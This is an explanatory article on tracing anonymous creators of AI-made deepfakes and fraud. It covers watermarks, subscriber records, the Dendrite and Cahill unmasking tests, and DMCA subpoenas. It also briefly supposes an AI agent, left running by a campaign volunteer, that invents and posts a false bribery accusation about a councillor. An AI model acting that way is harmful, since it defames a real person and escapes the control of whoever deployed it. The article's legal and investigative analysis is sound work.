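# Tracing anonymous creators of harmful AI-generated content

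## What it takes to name the person behind a piece of AI content

Tracing AI-generated content means identifying the person responsible for a picture, recording, video or text made with an artificial intelligence (AI) system and published without a real name. Cases include sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), cloned voices used to ask a relative or an employee for money, other kinds of fraud, and defamation. Most legal remedies require a name, because a victim cannot collect damages from an unknown person and a prosecutor cannot put one on trial. The identifying evidence comes mainly from company records, which a court can order a company to hand over, and sometimes from marks that AI companies place in the content.

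Arbatman and Villasenor (2022) point out in *Anonymous Expression and "Unmasking" in Civil and Criminal Proceedings* that "anonymous" posts are nearly always pseudonymous, meaning that the logs of some service or device usually contain information linking the false name to a person. The hard part is getting those logs lawfully before somebody deletes them, and then reading them correctly. Care is also needed because a method that identifies a blackmailer works equally well on a whistleblower, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects anonymous speech, though not defamation or true threats.

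### The chain

The creator of a piece of content is the person who used an AI system to make it. The provider is the company that runs the AI model or generation service, and the platform is the service where someone posts or shares the content. A full trace runs from the content to the AI tool, the account on that tool, the account that posted the content, a network address or payment, a device, and finally a person, and each link needs its own evidence.

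| Link | What supports it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Content to AI tool | A mark in the file, or the provider's record of its outputs | Somebody strips the file, or the tool never marked it |
| AI tool to account on the tool | The provider's logs of who generated what | A shared account, deleted logs, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine |
| Account on the tool to posting account | The same email address, payment card or network address on both; close timing | The creator passed the file to somebody else, who posted it |
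| Posting account to network address or payment | The platform's sign-in logs and billing records | A VPN (a relay that hides the user's own address), a prepaid card, a foreign host that ignores the request |
| Network address or payment to device | Internet provider's records, router logs, app-store receipts | Public Wi-Fi, a prepaid phone with no name attached, a router that keeps no logs |
| Device to person | Files and messages on the device, witnesses, an admission | Several people use the device, or the owner has wiped it |

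All of this requires a copy of the content, which investigators do not always have. In August 2025, girls at a Louisiana middle school reported that fake nudes of them were circulating on Snapchat, an app that deletes messages seconds after viewing. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, write that a sheriff's deputy searched social media and found nothing, no pupil took responsibility, and the principal doubted that the pictures existed. That afternoon, a boy was showing them to a friend on the school bus. One of the girls hit him, and a disciplinary panel expelled her. The sheriff's department charged one boy on the day of her hearing, three weeks after the fight, and a second in December.

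The chain is also less linear than the table suggests. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, separates the creation of synthetic content from its publication, and the two stages leave records with different companies. Investigators who start from the AI tool are looking for the creator, while those who start from the posting account are looking for the poster, who may be somebody else. The operator of the service is yet another person, and someone who runs a "nudify" app, which turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes, may never have seen the picture in question.

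Which of these people matters depends on the law. The Louisiana boys faced charges of disseminating AI-made images, an offence that a person can commit by posting images someone else made. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) explains that Pennsylvania prosecutors can also charge the creator of a sexual deepfake of a minor with digital forgery. For that charge, they need evidence about who used the tool.

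### Naming the tool and naming the user

Tool-level attribution identifies the AI system that produced an item, while user-level attribution identifies which account or user of that system produced it. *SoK* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI content, lists these as separate aims, along with the simpler aim of detecting that an AI made the item at all. Identifying a popular tool may still leave millions of possible users.

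Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the date of a photograph, but separate from the image itself. Provenance metadata records how the file was made and with what tool. A screenshot copies only the image, so it does not include this metadata.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself (its pixels, sound or choice of words) that a detector with the right key can find. Some watermarks show only that they are present, while others carry a payload, a string of bits that can identify a model or, if the provider chooses, a user. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says watermarks can survive screenshots and re-recording, but NIST judged most schemes of 2024 vulnerable to deliberate removal.

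Fingerprinting reduces each output to a compact description, which the provider stores. The provider can later match a found item to that description, even after some alteration. Logging, usually used for text, stores the output word for word. Neither method adds anything to the file that a creator could remove, but a match is possible only if the provider kept the record.

European rules on marking AI content do little to identify users. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has required providers to mark synthetic content since 2 August 2026, with a grace period for older systems that ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's page on the accompanying code of practice. Kalina Bontcheva, Anja Bechmann and four other independent experts drafted that code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), as a voluntary guide to compliance. It encourages providers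 to record the names of the AI system and the company, and the time of generation. Under the code, providers should keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. Fingerprinting and logging are optional, cover only outputs, and create no general duty to keep prompts. A provider can therefore comply in full without tying any file to a user, so identifying the user depends on whatever account records the provider keeps for its own purposes.

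If a file carries no mark, an investigator can still use software to guess which tool made the image from how it looks. This is harder than detecting that an image is synthetic, as *IncreFA* (2026) notes, and one family of methods needs access to the suspect model's internal parameters, which outsiders seldom get. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The classifier did well on the kinds of image it was trained on but often failed on images from unseen or newly released generators, a serious weakness because new image tools keep appearing.

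Text is a partial exception. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. On texts from eight other developers, accuracy was at most 35%. The models usually attributed the output of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, which is a false match (a result that ties content to a tool or user that did not make it).

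With human-written text, the same method can skip the intermediate steps and identify the author directly. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. However, the method relies on the model having seen a lot of the person's writing in training, so it is unlikely to identify a teenager posting from a new account. Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by writers it did not know and identified none of the writers. Even when Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or higher, it named the wrong author 13% of the time, so its answers can serve as leads but are far too unreliable to support an accusation.

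### From an account to a person

The usual way to identify an anonymous poster is through network records. Arbatman and Villasenor give the example of someone who reviews a business on Yelp from a laptop at work, using a false name and an email address created for the purpose. Yelp still logs an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The internet provider can tie that number to a router in a particular building. The router's records, if it keeps them, show which laptop was communicating with Yelp at that time. The email address provides a second lead, because the email company has logged the IP addresses from which the reviewer created and used it.

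Tools exist to defeat each step. Tor, a browser that passes traffic through a series of relays, shows the website only the last relay's address, so a court that wants to unmask a Tor user would not know whom to name in its order. Some relays may also be abroad, where an order is hard to enforce. A "burner" phone, bought so that no phone company can link it to its owner, has a similar effect as long as the user stays off nearby Wi-Fi. Arbatman and Villasenor add that the overwhelming majority of internet users do not take such precautions.

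How someone can use this trail to identify a creator depends on who they are. The basic tool is the subpoena, a formal demand for records or testimony that is often sent without a judge's review. It usually produces subscriber records, meaning the name, email address, phone number, payment details and IP addresses that a company holds about an account.

- A private plaintiff can sue a "Doe defendant", a placeholder for the unknown person, and seek an unmasking order that makes a company disclose who is behind the account, which American courts grant or refuse under tests such as those from the *Dendrite* and *Cahill* rulings.
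- Police and prosecutors can demand records too, in serious cases through a grand jury (a panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes), and with a warrant they can search homes and seize devices.
- A provider can search its own records without asking anybody, close the account and alert the police, but it cannot force another company to disclose anything.

### A worked example

In this invented case, an account called qx7731 posts a fake nude of a 15-year-old pupil on a photo-sharing platform at 9:14 p.m. on a Monday. A friend notes the account name and the time. The girl's parents call the police, but the account is gone by morning.

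The police obtain the uploaded file and the subscriber records from the platform. The file has no provenance metadata, because whoever posted the picture uploaded a screenshot of it. It also has no watermark, because the app that made it runs an open-weight model and the app's operator never added one. For now, the police cannot trace the poster through the app.

The subscriber records are more useful. The account name is false and the email address is a day old, but the platform logged a sign-in at 9:11 p.m. from a home internet connection. The internet provider's records lead to a house near the school, where the contract is in a mother's name. Her two sons use the same Wi-Fi, a classmate of the elder son was visiting that evening, and the router kept no logs. Publishing the mother's name at this point would mean accusing an innocent woman.

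With a warrant, the police search the phones. The elder son's phone has an app-store receipt for a nudify app, dated Sunday, and that payment lets them resume tracing the picture through the tool. The app's operator has a record of a picture generated from his account at 8:40 p.m. The son admits making it and says he sent it to the classmate, whose phone has the login for qx7731. The police needed both trails to find out that one boy created the picture and another posted it.

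Small changes would have ended the search early. If the classmate had used a VPN, the platform's log would have led to the VPN company, and a foreign company that keeps no logs has nothing to hand over. If the elder son had run the model on his own computer, no provider would have had a record of the picture. If the brothers had shared one tablet and one passcode, the evidence on it would have fitted either of them.

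In real school cases, the police can have a suspect without knowing what he made. In December 2025, five girls at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania heard that a male classmate had made sexual videos of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the principal said the school had no authority over pupils' phones and that only the police could have them searched. Parents said the boy admitted to a milder kind of video than the one the girls had heard about, but the app was gone from his phone and the videos were not on it. The police told parents that they had not sent subpoenas to the app or to any social media company. They charged a juvenile with harassment, but nobody established what he had made.

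Other traces existed. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* quotes Snapchat messages in which the boy told friends he had spent $250 on the app, a subscription bought through Apple's App Store. He said he was writing from a school-issued device. These details point to a payment record, a second device and several witnesses.

In the nearby Council Rock district, police did send a subpoena to Snapchat. Parents say it produced images of 11 victims and data showing that a second boy was involved. They still suspect that more pictures existed, partly because the school waited five days before calling the police, which left time to delete them. Sometimes the creator can be identified without technical evidence. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists a Texas case from April 2026 in which a 17-year-old reportedly admitted to making a fake nude of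 a classmate and posting it.

Long chains are fragile because every link has to hold. The chain from a post to a person has five links: post to account, account to IP address, address to household, household to device, and device to person. If each link holds 80% of the time and the links fail independently, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about one time in three. A second, equally reliable and independent trail, such as one through a payment, would raise the chance that at least one trail succeeds to 1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55.

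The 80% figure is illustrative, and real links are not independent. Someone who uses a VPN is more likely to have also bought a prepaid phone. If every link holds for the four creators in five who take no precautions, and every link breaks for the fifth, who takes every precaution, then each link still holds 80% of the time, but so does the whole chain. If instead each of the five links fails for a different fifth of creators, the chain never holds. Schoolchildren on the family Wi-Fi are probably closer to the first pattern. Professional fraudsters are a different population, and an average over both groups would be a poor estimate for either.

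## Dendrite and Cahill: when American courts will name an anonymous speaker

A platform may have the records needed to identify a poster but refuse to give them to a private plaintiff without a court order. American judges do not grant these orders automatically, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. The leading case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, some of them unsigned, although Ohio required political literature to carry a name and address. The state fined her $100. The Federal Election Commission's case summary, *McIntyre v. Ohio*, explains that the US Supreme Court rejected both of Ohio's justifications. Ohio wanted to prevent fraud and libel, but it already had other laws against them. It also wanted to help voters judge the message, but the name of a private citizen they have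 never heard of does little to help them.

*McIntyre* struck down a law that required campaign literature to carry the name of the person responsible for it. It did not settle what a court should do when a plaintiff says a particular anonymous statement has injured her and asks for the speaker's name so that she can sue. A court can decide whether the statement is defamatory only by hearing the case, and the case can hardly proceed against someone the plaintiff cannot find. The judge therefore has to decide whether to reveal the speaker's name first, and that disclosure cannot be undone if the claim later fails.

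In Stanford Law School's *NY Appellate Court Protects Anonymous Speech Following Juelsgaard Clinic Brief*, the law clinic behind a brief for Reddit, Yelp and other platforms says that naming the author of one post can expose everything else that person wrote under the same account, such as posts about an employer or a divorce. The clinic adds that the plaintiff may drop the suit after learning the name and retaliate privately.

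### Nine posts about a software company

The first appeals court to set out a full procedure for deciding when to name an anonymous speaker was the Superior Court of New Jersey (2001), in *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*. Dendrite, which sold software and services to drug companies, had told regulators in August 1999 that it might be able to book licence fees from some newer products as soon as it delivered them. A research firm called this a change in accounting that made earnings look better, but Dendrite denied making any change. Between March and June 2000, someone using the name "xxplrr" posted nine comments on Yahoo's message board for the company. Three repeated the claim about revenue. Another said that Dendrite's president was trying to sell the company and that two larger software firms had turned him down.

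Dendrite sued several Doe defendants and asked for permission to get their names from Yahoo. The trial judge let it identify two of the others, but not xxplrr. Dendrite appealed, and the higher court used the case to set out what a plaintiff must do before a judge will order disclosure:

1. Notify the anonymous poster, including by a message on the same board, and allow time to oppose the request.
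2. Identify the exact statements that are supposed to be unlawful.
3. State a claim that would survive a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and looks only at whether they would amount to a legal claim.
4. Produce a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence on each element of the claim to support a verdict if nobody rebuts it.
5. Persuade the judge on balance. The judge weighs the right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the plaintiff's need for the name.

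Later courts usually count four steps, because they treat the legal check and the evidence as one.

Dendrite's complaint was good enough to survive a motion to dismiss. The company had identified the words and the pseudonym and shown that the posts appeared on Yahoo. It lost because it lacked evidence of harm. A vice-president had certified that the posts "may" damage hiring, but gave no example of anyone who had turned down a job. The company also blamed xxplrr for movements in its share price, so the judges checked the trading records. The price had fallen on three of the days that followed a posting and risen on five, for a net gain of 3⅝ points. The lack of evidence decided the appeal, so the judges did not need to apply the balancing test.

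A better-documented claim could pass the test. In a companion case, *Immunomedics v. Doe*, a poster called "moonshine_fr" had written about shortages at a drug company and a manager's coming dismissal. The Digital Media Law Project, a database of online speech cases, records that the company admitted the posts were true but said she had broken a confidentiality agreement. The court applied the *Dendrite* steps, found enough evidence that she was an employee, and allowed disclosure of her identity. It rejected her argument that she should have a chance to disprove the claim before losing her anonymity.

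### Delaware drops the balancing

Four years later, the Delaware Supreme Court decided *John Doe No. 1 v. Patrick Cahill and Julia Cahill* (2005). On a local newspaper's blog, someone called "Proud Citizen" had accused Patrick Cahill, a councilman in the town of Smyrna, of "obvious mental deterioration" and called him paranoid. Cahill and his wife sued. They got an IP address from the blog's owner and traced it to the internet provider Comcast, which notified its customer, as a federal statute required. The customer went to court to keep Comcast from revealing the customer's name.

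The trial judge ordered disclosure anyway, asking only whether the Cahills had a legitimate, good-faith basis for suing, whether the name was directly relevant, and whether they could get it elsewhere. Under this standard, he thought even the spelling "Gahill" might support a claim, because it could suggest that a married man was having an affair with another man. The Delaware Supreme Court thought the spelling was as likely to be a typing error.

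The Cahill test borrows from summary judgment, the procedure by which a judge ends a case before trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. To learn a speaker's name, a plaintiff must produce enough evidence to survive a summary judgment motion, which in practice means prima facie evidence on each element, as in New Jersey. The judges kept the notice requirement. They dropped the balancing step, reasoning that "The summary judgment test is itself the balance," and the separate duty to set out the speaker's exact words, since any serious plaintiff will quote them.

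The press-freedom group RCFP considered that last change a loss for anonymous writers. It would hurt them in a narrow set of cases, where the plaintiff has evidence but the speaker has an unusual reason to fear exposure, such as threats of violence. A New Jersey judge can weigh those threats, while the Delaware test has no separate step for considering them.

Under American libel law, a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Few plaintiffs can produce evidence of a stranger's state of mind, so the Delaware court let them wait until after the unmasking to prove malice. Before then, it required evidence only on the five elements that a plaintiff can prove without knowing who the speaker is: that the statement is defamatory, concerns the plaintiff, reached the public, would strike a third party as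 defamatory, and is false.

Cahill still lost, because the judges held that no reasonable person would read the posts as statements of fact. The blog's guidelines described it as a forum for opinions, and another reader had already dismissed Proud Citizen as angry and unconvincing. The judges ordered the trial court to dismiss the claim permanently. The Digital Media Law Project lists later news stories that identified the blogger at the centre of the lawsuit and reported a settlement, so the ruling may not have kept the name secret.

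Dendrite might have fared better in Delaware. The company's lack of proof of damage, which defeated it in New Jersey, would have mattered less there because Delaware does not require such proof for a statement that is libellous on its face. How demanding an unmasking test is depends on the underlying claim, which states define differently.

### The range of tests

Other courts have adopted standards at various points between the Smyrna trial judge's approach and New Jersey's. *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online Speech* (Krawiec and Parnham, 2018) surveys the state rulings. Krawiec and Parnham, both lawyers, had represented defendants in one of the cases they discuss. The table adds New York's more recent decision.

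| What the plaintiff must show | Examples |
|---|---|
| A good-faith basis for the claim and a need for the name | Virginia trial court in a case about AOL (2000); Virginia later wrote its own test into a statute |
| A claim that would survive a motion to dismiss | Federal court in California (1999); Illinois Supreme Court (2015) |
| Evidence that would survive summary judgment | Delaware (2005) |
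| Evidence on each element, plus balancing | New Jersey (2001); Pennsylvania (2011), which also wants a sworn statement of good faith and necessity; New York appeals court (2024) |

A motion to dismiss tests only what the plaintiff alleges, and according to the privacy blog TeachPrivacy, only really frivolous cases fail it. Dendrite would have learned the anonymous poster's name under that standard. In 2009, Maryland's highest court looked for a middle position. It adopted a version of the New Jersey and Delaware approach but rejected summary judgment as too heavy a burden.

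In 2013, Michigan's Court of Appeals declined to adopt either the Dendrite or the Cahill test in a law school's case against an anonymous critic, because it thought the state's ordinary rules of procedure protected speakers well enough. A year later, the same court protected a poster whom the plaintiff had not tried to notify. It adopted the notice requirement and urged the legislature and the state's supreme court to add more protections. Neither had done so by 2016, when another panel of the court followed the 2013 ruling.

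New York had no definitive standard until 2024. GSB, an investment company, wanted the name of the person behind BehindMLM, a blog about multi-level marketing that had called GSB a Ponzi scheme. A trial court granted the subpoena although GSB had not made a preliminary showing that it had a case. The appeals court unanimously reversed, requiring reasonable efforts to notify the speaker and telling judges to consider the speech rights at stake, whether there is a prima facie case, and the balance between the parties. Stanford Law School's account comes from the winning side, but it reports that somebody had already threatened the blogger with violence, which is a good reason for the balancing step.

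Federal appeals courts have given less guidance. According to *Anonymity In Cyberspace* (Qasir, 2013), the Fourth and Ninth Circuits had recognised a right to speak anonymously online without setting a test for it. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit let stand one trial judge's use of the summary-judgment standard but set aside another's because the second judge had not first identified the kind of speech involved. The Sixth Circuit told a trial court to presume in favour of naming an anonymous defendant who had already lost a copyright case, because the infringing speech had no First Amendment protection.

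Arbatman and Villasenor found that, as of 2022, only a minority of jurisdictions had clear precedents on when to identify an anonymous speaker. Only Virginia and Washington, D.C. had statutes on the procedure, and the D.C. statute covers only advocacy on public issues. These precedents and statutes do not govern criminal investigations, where prosecutors have to meet a lower standard. Copyright owners can separately use a subpoena issued by a court clerk.

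A plaintiff cannot always escape a strict test by suing somewhere else. Virginia's Supreme Court has held that when the witness or documents are in another state, that state's law generally governs the subpoena. In another case, a plaintiff whose subpoena had failed in California tried again in Maine, and the Maine court held her to the California result.

### For and against a high bar

The Delaware judges worried mainly that some plaintiffs care more about identifying a critic than about winning the case. Unmasking the critic is itself a form of relief, and a plaintiff who obtains it on a weak claim can then drop the case and retaliate. Other critics will notice and keep quiet. A low standard cannot filter out these suits because even a silly claim can be adequately pleaded.

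Recent government demands suggest that the worry is reasonable, although they were not defamation suits. The ACLU's *Department of Homeland Security Withdraws Subpoena Targeting Man Who Criticized Them* (2026) describes a man who emailed an official to ask for decent treatment of an asylum seeker. The department sent Google a subpoena for his personal information, then withdrew it about a week after he challenged it in court. The department also withdrew its summonses for the identities of people who had posted videos of immigration agents. The withdrawals seem to have depended mainly on notice, since people can't contest a request they don't know about.

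There are also arguments on the victims' side. *Grappling With 'Cybersmear'* (Pizzi, 2001) argued that people post things under apparent anonymity that they would not otherwise have sent. The Illinois Supreme Court justified a lower bar on the ground that defamation has no constitutional protection. Plaintiffs must also pay to assemble evidence before the defendant has answered any questions, and the process can be slow. Dendrite waited more than 13 months from its complaint to the appeal ruling, and the Cahills waited 11 months. Both lost, and a stronger claim might move faster, but a platform could delete its sign-in logs in much less time unless the plaintiff gets it to preserve them.

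Courts designed the strict tests for cases about criticism, where plaintiffs mostly complain of words that might be true or might be opinion. But a woman who finds a fake nude of herself online has the picture and can swear that she never posed for it, so she will often have her evidence on the first day. The evidence requirement is probably easier for her to meet than it was for Dendrite, while the lawyer's fees and the delay are a greater burden. The Delaware court noted that defamed people can reply on the same blog, but a reply would not help her.

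New Jersey courts have adjusted the *Dendrite* test when the speech has low value. In *Warren Hospital v. John Does*, hackers had broken into a hospital's network and sent defamatory messages to its staff, and the Superior Court of New Jersey held that it was a mistake to apply *Dendrite* strictly. In another New Jersey case, the judges said that publicly accusing people of adultery was not the kind of debate the First Amendment protects, and counted this in favour of disclosure.

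Arbatman and Villasenor would make such adjustments explicit. They propose that courts require prima facie evidence and then weigh the type of speech, whether the anonymous person is a party to the case or only a witness, and the harm a wrong decision would do in each direction. Wrongly refusing to name the creator of a sexual deepfake leaves that person free to make more, while wrongly naming someone who wrote a bad review of an employer can get the reviewer fired. This seems better than lowering the standard in every case, though it gives judges more discretion and makes results harder to predict.

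### An invented recording of a councillor

Few rulings, if any, apply these tests to AI-made content. Hermes (2026), in *The MLRC Digital Review*, a media law digest, lists five disputes about anonymity from December 2025 and January 2026 and describes none as an attempt to unmask the maker of AI content. A two-month digest can easily miss trial-court orders. Deepfake suits in the news can also concern the plaintiffs' anonymity. Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reports that a federal judge in California let women suing xAI over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable. Courts have denied the same request from other plaintiffs, including one in a Colorado cryptocurrency case where a defendant already knew who the plaintiff was. A victim who sues to identify an anonymous creator may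 therefore have to reveal her own name.

Suppose an anonymous account posts a 40-second recording in which Ruth Vale, a town councillor, seems to offer a developer her vote for $20,000. The caption reads "Our councillor has a price list." Vale never said the words; someone typed them into a voice-cloning service. She sues a Doe defendant for defamation and asks a judge to order the platform to disclose the account's subscriber records.

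Her lawyer can easily give notice by posting a message under the recording and asking the platform to forward another to the poster. Courts have generally accepted such reasonable efforts, even where the poster would have to log in again to see the message. She then supplies a transcript and the caption. An accusation of bribery is plainly defamatory if false, so her claim would survive a motion to dismiss.

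Vale can prove publication with a saved copy. The caption and the voice show that the recording is about her, and a neighbour who believed it can swear that they did. The Delaware court accepts a plaintiff's own factual statement under oath as evidence of falsity, so Vale swears that the conversation never took place. The developer's sworn statement would help, as would a diary placing her in another town on the supposed date. In New Jersey she should add evidence of harm, perhaps a letter removing her from a committee, because Dendrite lost for lack of it.

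None of this requires her to prove that the recording is synthetic, which is a separate question from whether it is false. An actor's impression could defame her as much as a cloned voice, while a real conversation re-created with a cloned voice might accurately report what she said. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, points out that provenance metadata may confirm that an AI tool was used on a file at some stage, but does not establish whether the claims in the file are true. A whistleblower who used AI software to remove restaurant noise from a genuine recording could leave the same metadata.

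Evidence that the clip is synthetic becomes important if the poster contests her claim. Suppose he tells the court through a lawyer, still anonymously, that he recorded the conversation himself. Vale has sworn the opposite. A court would not decide at summary judgment which of them is lying, because a real dispute of fact goes to trial, so under the Delaware test she would probably get the name. That is the right result if the recording is fake, but a corrupt councillor willing to commit perjury could use the same test to unmask the person who caught her. A New Jersey judge could still consider the strength of her case when balancing. A watermark from a voice-cloning company, or a forensic report matching the clip to her public speeches, would then count heavily for her, much more than a bare denial.

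The judge would also ask whether Vale needs the order. In one New Jersey case, a teacher wanted to unmask the author of hostile emails, and the court refused partly because he had not pursued obvious leads, such as the names of students he had had trouble with. If she already knows that one rival's campaign manager sent the clip to reporters, she might have to question him first.

As an elected official, Vale must eventually prove actual malice, but Delaware and Indiana would not require her to do so before the poster is unmasked. An Indiana appeals court said in 2012 that *Dendrite*, taken literally, would not work there because it would require that proof too early. After the unmasking, AI can make actual malice easier to prove, since someone who typed the bribe into a voice cloner knew that she had not spoken those words. However, the order identifies the poster, who may not be the creator.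 If he received the file from a friend and honestly believed it, he has a good defence, and Vale has unmasked someone who owes her no damages. She would then have to ask him who sent it.

A case over parody can end before anyone loses anonymity. If the recording has Vale selling the town hall to Martians, no reasonable listener would take it as fact, and her claim fails on its first element under any of the tests. Harder cases depend on context. The Delaware judges drew on an Ohio ruling in which the court considered the specific language, whether anyone could verify the statement, the surrounding text, and the wider social setting. A clip of a plausible bribe would probably be safe on an account called "Smyrna Satire", but not if someone reposted it elsewhere as a leak.

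The court's remarks on online speech may also fit this kind of case badly. In 2005 it reasoned that readers do not expect facts from blogs because blogs are full of spelling mistakes and exaggeration. A realistic recording gives listeners no sign that it is somebody's opinion, and it is effective because they believe they are hearing the councillor herself.

### Whether AI output is speech

All these tests assume that the anonymous person has a speech right at stake. Some legal scholars deny that a language model's output is speech under the First Amendment, and Branum sets out their main arguments. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reason that no human speaker knows the content of a model's output when the model produces it. Peter Salib argues that the output is not the protected speech of the model, its developer or its user. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models do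 not intend to communicate. But Benjamin Wittes has argued that existing doctrine, followed faithfully, already protects model output.

Courts have barely begun to address whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a chatbot, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and she still let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

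A no-speech rule would probably change little for Vale's recording, because a person chose the words, picked her voice and published the result with a caption. Under most versions of the theory, output gains protection when a person adopts it as their own, and posting the recording as an accusation looks like adoption. A better test would be a campaign volunteer who tells an AI agent to promote a candidate and leaves it running for weeks. If the agent invents and posts the bribery story, Vale could argue that no human spoke and that she should not have to satisfy *Dendrite*.

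The volunteer might answer that he had read and approved the post. But proving it could mean coming forward and giving up the anonymity he was trying to defend. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo make the same point about people accused of running bots. Branum, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, uses it to argue against a general no-speech rule. The objection is strongest where the law puts the burden of proof on the speaker. If the plaintiff had to show that no person had written or approved the words, an innocent anonymous writer would have much less to fear.

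Branum also expects states to use a no-speech rule to justify checks before anyone posts. The Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age to see sexual material online, treating the burden on adults as incidental because minors have no right to that material. A state could similarly argue that a rule allowing only verified humans to post on a large platform targets unprotected machine output and burdens people only incidentally. But the Texas law covered only one category of content, while a posting rule would cover every subject, including political speech like McIntyre's leaflets.

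## Copyright subpoenas and requests from abroad: how unmasking works in practice

A defamation plaintiff in New Jersey or Delaware needs evidence before a judge will name the speaker, but a copyright owner can start by asking a court clerk for a subpoena. Under Section 512(h) of the US copyright statute, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, the subpoena makes a service provider identify an alleged infringer. The applicant files a copy of its takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration about how it will use the name. No lawsuit is necessary, as the law firm Proskauer explains in *Unmasking Anonymous Copyright Infringers* (2022), and the provider must "expeditiously disclose" the identifying information it has. A judge reviews the request only if someone contests it, usually with a motion to quash (cancel) the subpoena.

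The procedure attracts people whose real complaint isn't about copyright. An accurate report or an insult gives its target no defamation claim, but copyright infringement does not depend on whether a post is true. If the post includes a photo or a few seconds of video, whoever owns that material can ask for the poster's name. In his blog post *Court Greenlights Jehovah's Witnesses' Unmasking of Online Critic* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman calls section 512(h) a "fast lane" that Congress wrote without adequate privacy safeguards.

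### Six tweets about a billionaire

In October 2020, CallMeMoneyBags, a Twitter account with fewer than 400 followers, posted six tweets about the private-equity billionaire Brian Sheth. Each included a photo of a woman, and many hinted at an affair. Within days, a company called Bayside Advisory told Twitter that it owned the photos. It registered the copyrights, got Twitter to take the pictures down, and obtained a subpoena for the user's identity.

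Twitter refused to comply. A magistrate judge had the company email the user an invitation to defend the account anonymously. When nobody replied, she ordered Twitter to identify the user, saying she had too little evidence to find in the user's favour.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California reversed her decision in *In re DMCA § 512(h) Subpoena to Twitter, Inc* (2022). He used a two-step test much like the one in *Dendrite*. Bayside first needed a prima facie case of infringement, including evidence that the tweets were not fair use, which allows copying without permission for purposes such as criticism. The tweets made no money, they used the photos to mock the lives of the very rich, and Bayside could not explain how they would reduce its sales.

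Chhabria then weighed the interests on each side and wrote that Bayside would have lost "in a heartbeat" even with a good copyright claim. The company seemed to have been formed the month of the tweets and had never registered a copyright before. Its lawyer declared that Sheth did not own or control it, but could name only a "Mr. Kaufman" when the judge asked who worked there. Bayside turned down a hearing where it could have explained itself. It also had little to gain from a lawsuit, because the photos were already offline and its late registration limited any damages.

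The user stayed anonymous but had not tweeted since the court told Twitter to send the notice. Chhabria took this as some evidence that the user had chosen to stay silent rather than fight in court.

### Short clips and whole works

X, formerly Twitter, lost a similar fight in 2024. Cognosphere, the publisher of the video game Genshin Impact, wanted to identify whoever ran four accounts that it accused of leaking unreleased artwork. According to *X Loses Battle to Protect Genshin Impact Leaker's First Amendment Anonymity*, by the piracy-news site TorrentFreak, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang also required a prima facie case and balanced the interests. He further considered whether Cognosphere was acting in good faith and whether it could get the name elsewhere. Nobody appeared for the accounts, and Kang ordered disclosure because Cognosphere owned the artwork and posting it was neither political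 nor religious speech.

One subpoena can cover many people. In 2025, Tamaris, a gaming company in Gibraltar, obtained a subpoena for GoDaddy's records on 104 domain names whose operators it accused of cloning its games platform. According to TorrentFreak's *Judge: GoDaddy Must Unmask Owners of 100+ "Copyright-Infringing" Domains*, the filing fee was $52, which works out to 50 cents a domain. GoDaddy had until 16 June to answer but did not notify the operator of two of the domains until 25 July.

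That operator was the only one to object. Judge Timothy Sullivan excused the late filing because GoDaddy had caused the delay, but he rejected the arguments in it. He held that the statute sets no limit on how many people one subpoena can name and does not require evidence about each of them. The operator had not explained what running gaming software expressed, and the judge thought any speech involved was commercial, with little constitutional protection.

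Reddit has had more success in protecting a critic. In March 2025, a Reddit user posted a 27-second clip of Alireza Shafiei, who livestreams on TikTok for up to 16 hours a day, shouting sexual insults, and added a paragraph of criticism. Shafiei obtained a subpoena to identify the user, and Reddit resisted it. In June 2026, a federal court in California found that the post was fair use, because the user needed the clip to criticise what Shafiei had said in it. Shafiei argued that the criticism could reduce demand for his streams, but copyright law does not treat that as harm. Because there was no infringement, he had no right to the user's name, and the court did not need to weigh the user's speech rights. The lawyer Evan Brown notes in *Court will not allow TikTok creator to identify anonymous Redditor*, on his blog internetcases, that Shafiei himself had described the post as false and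 defamatory. A month after the ruling, another judge refused Shafiei's request about a 7-second clip.

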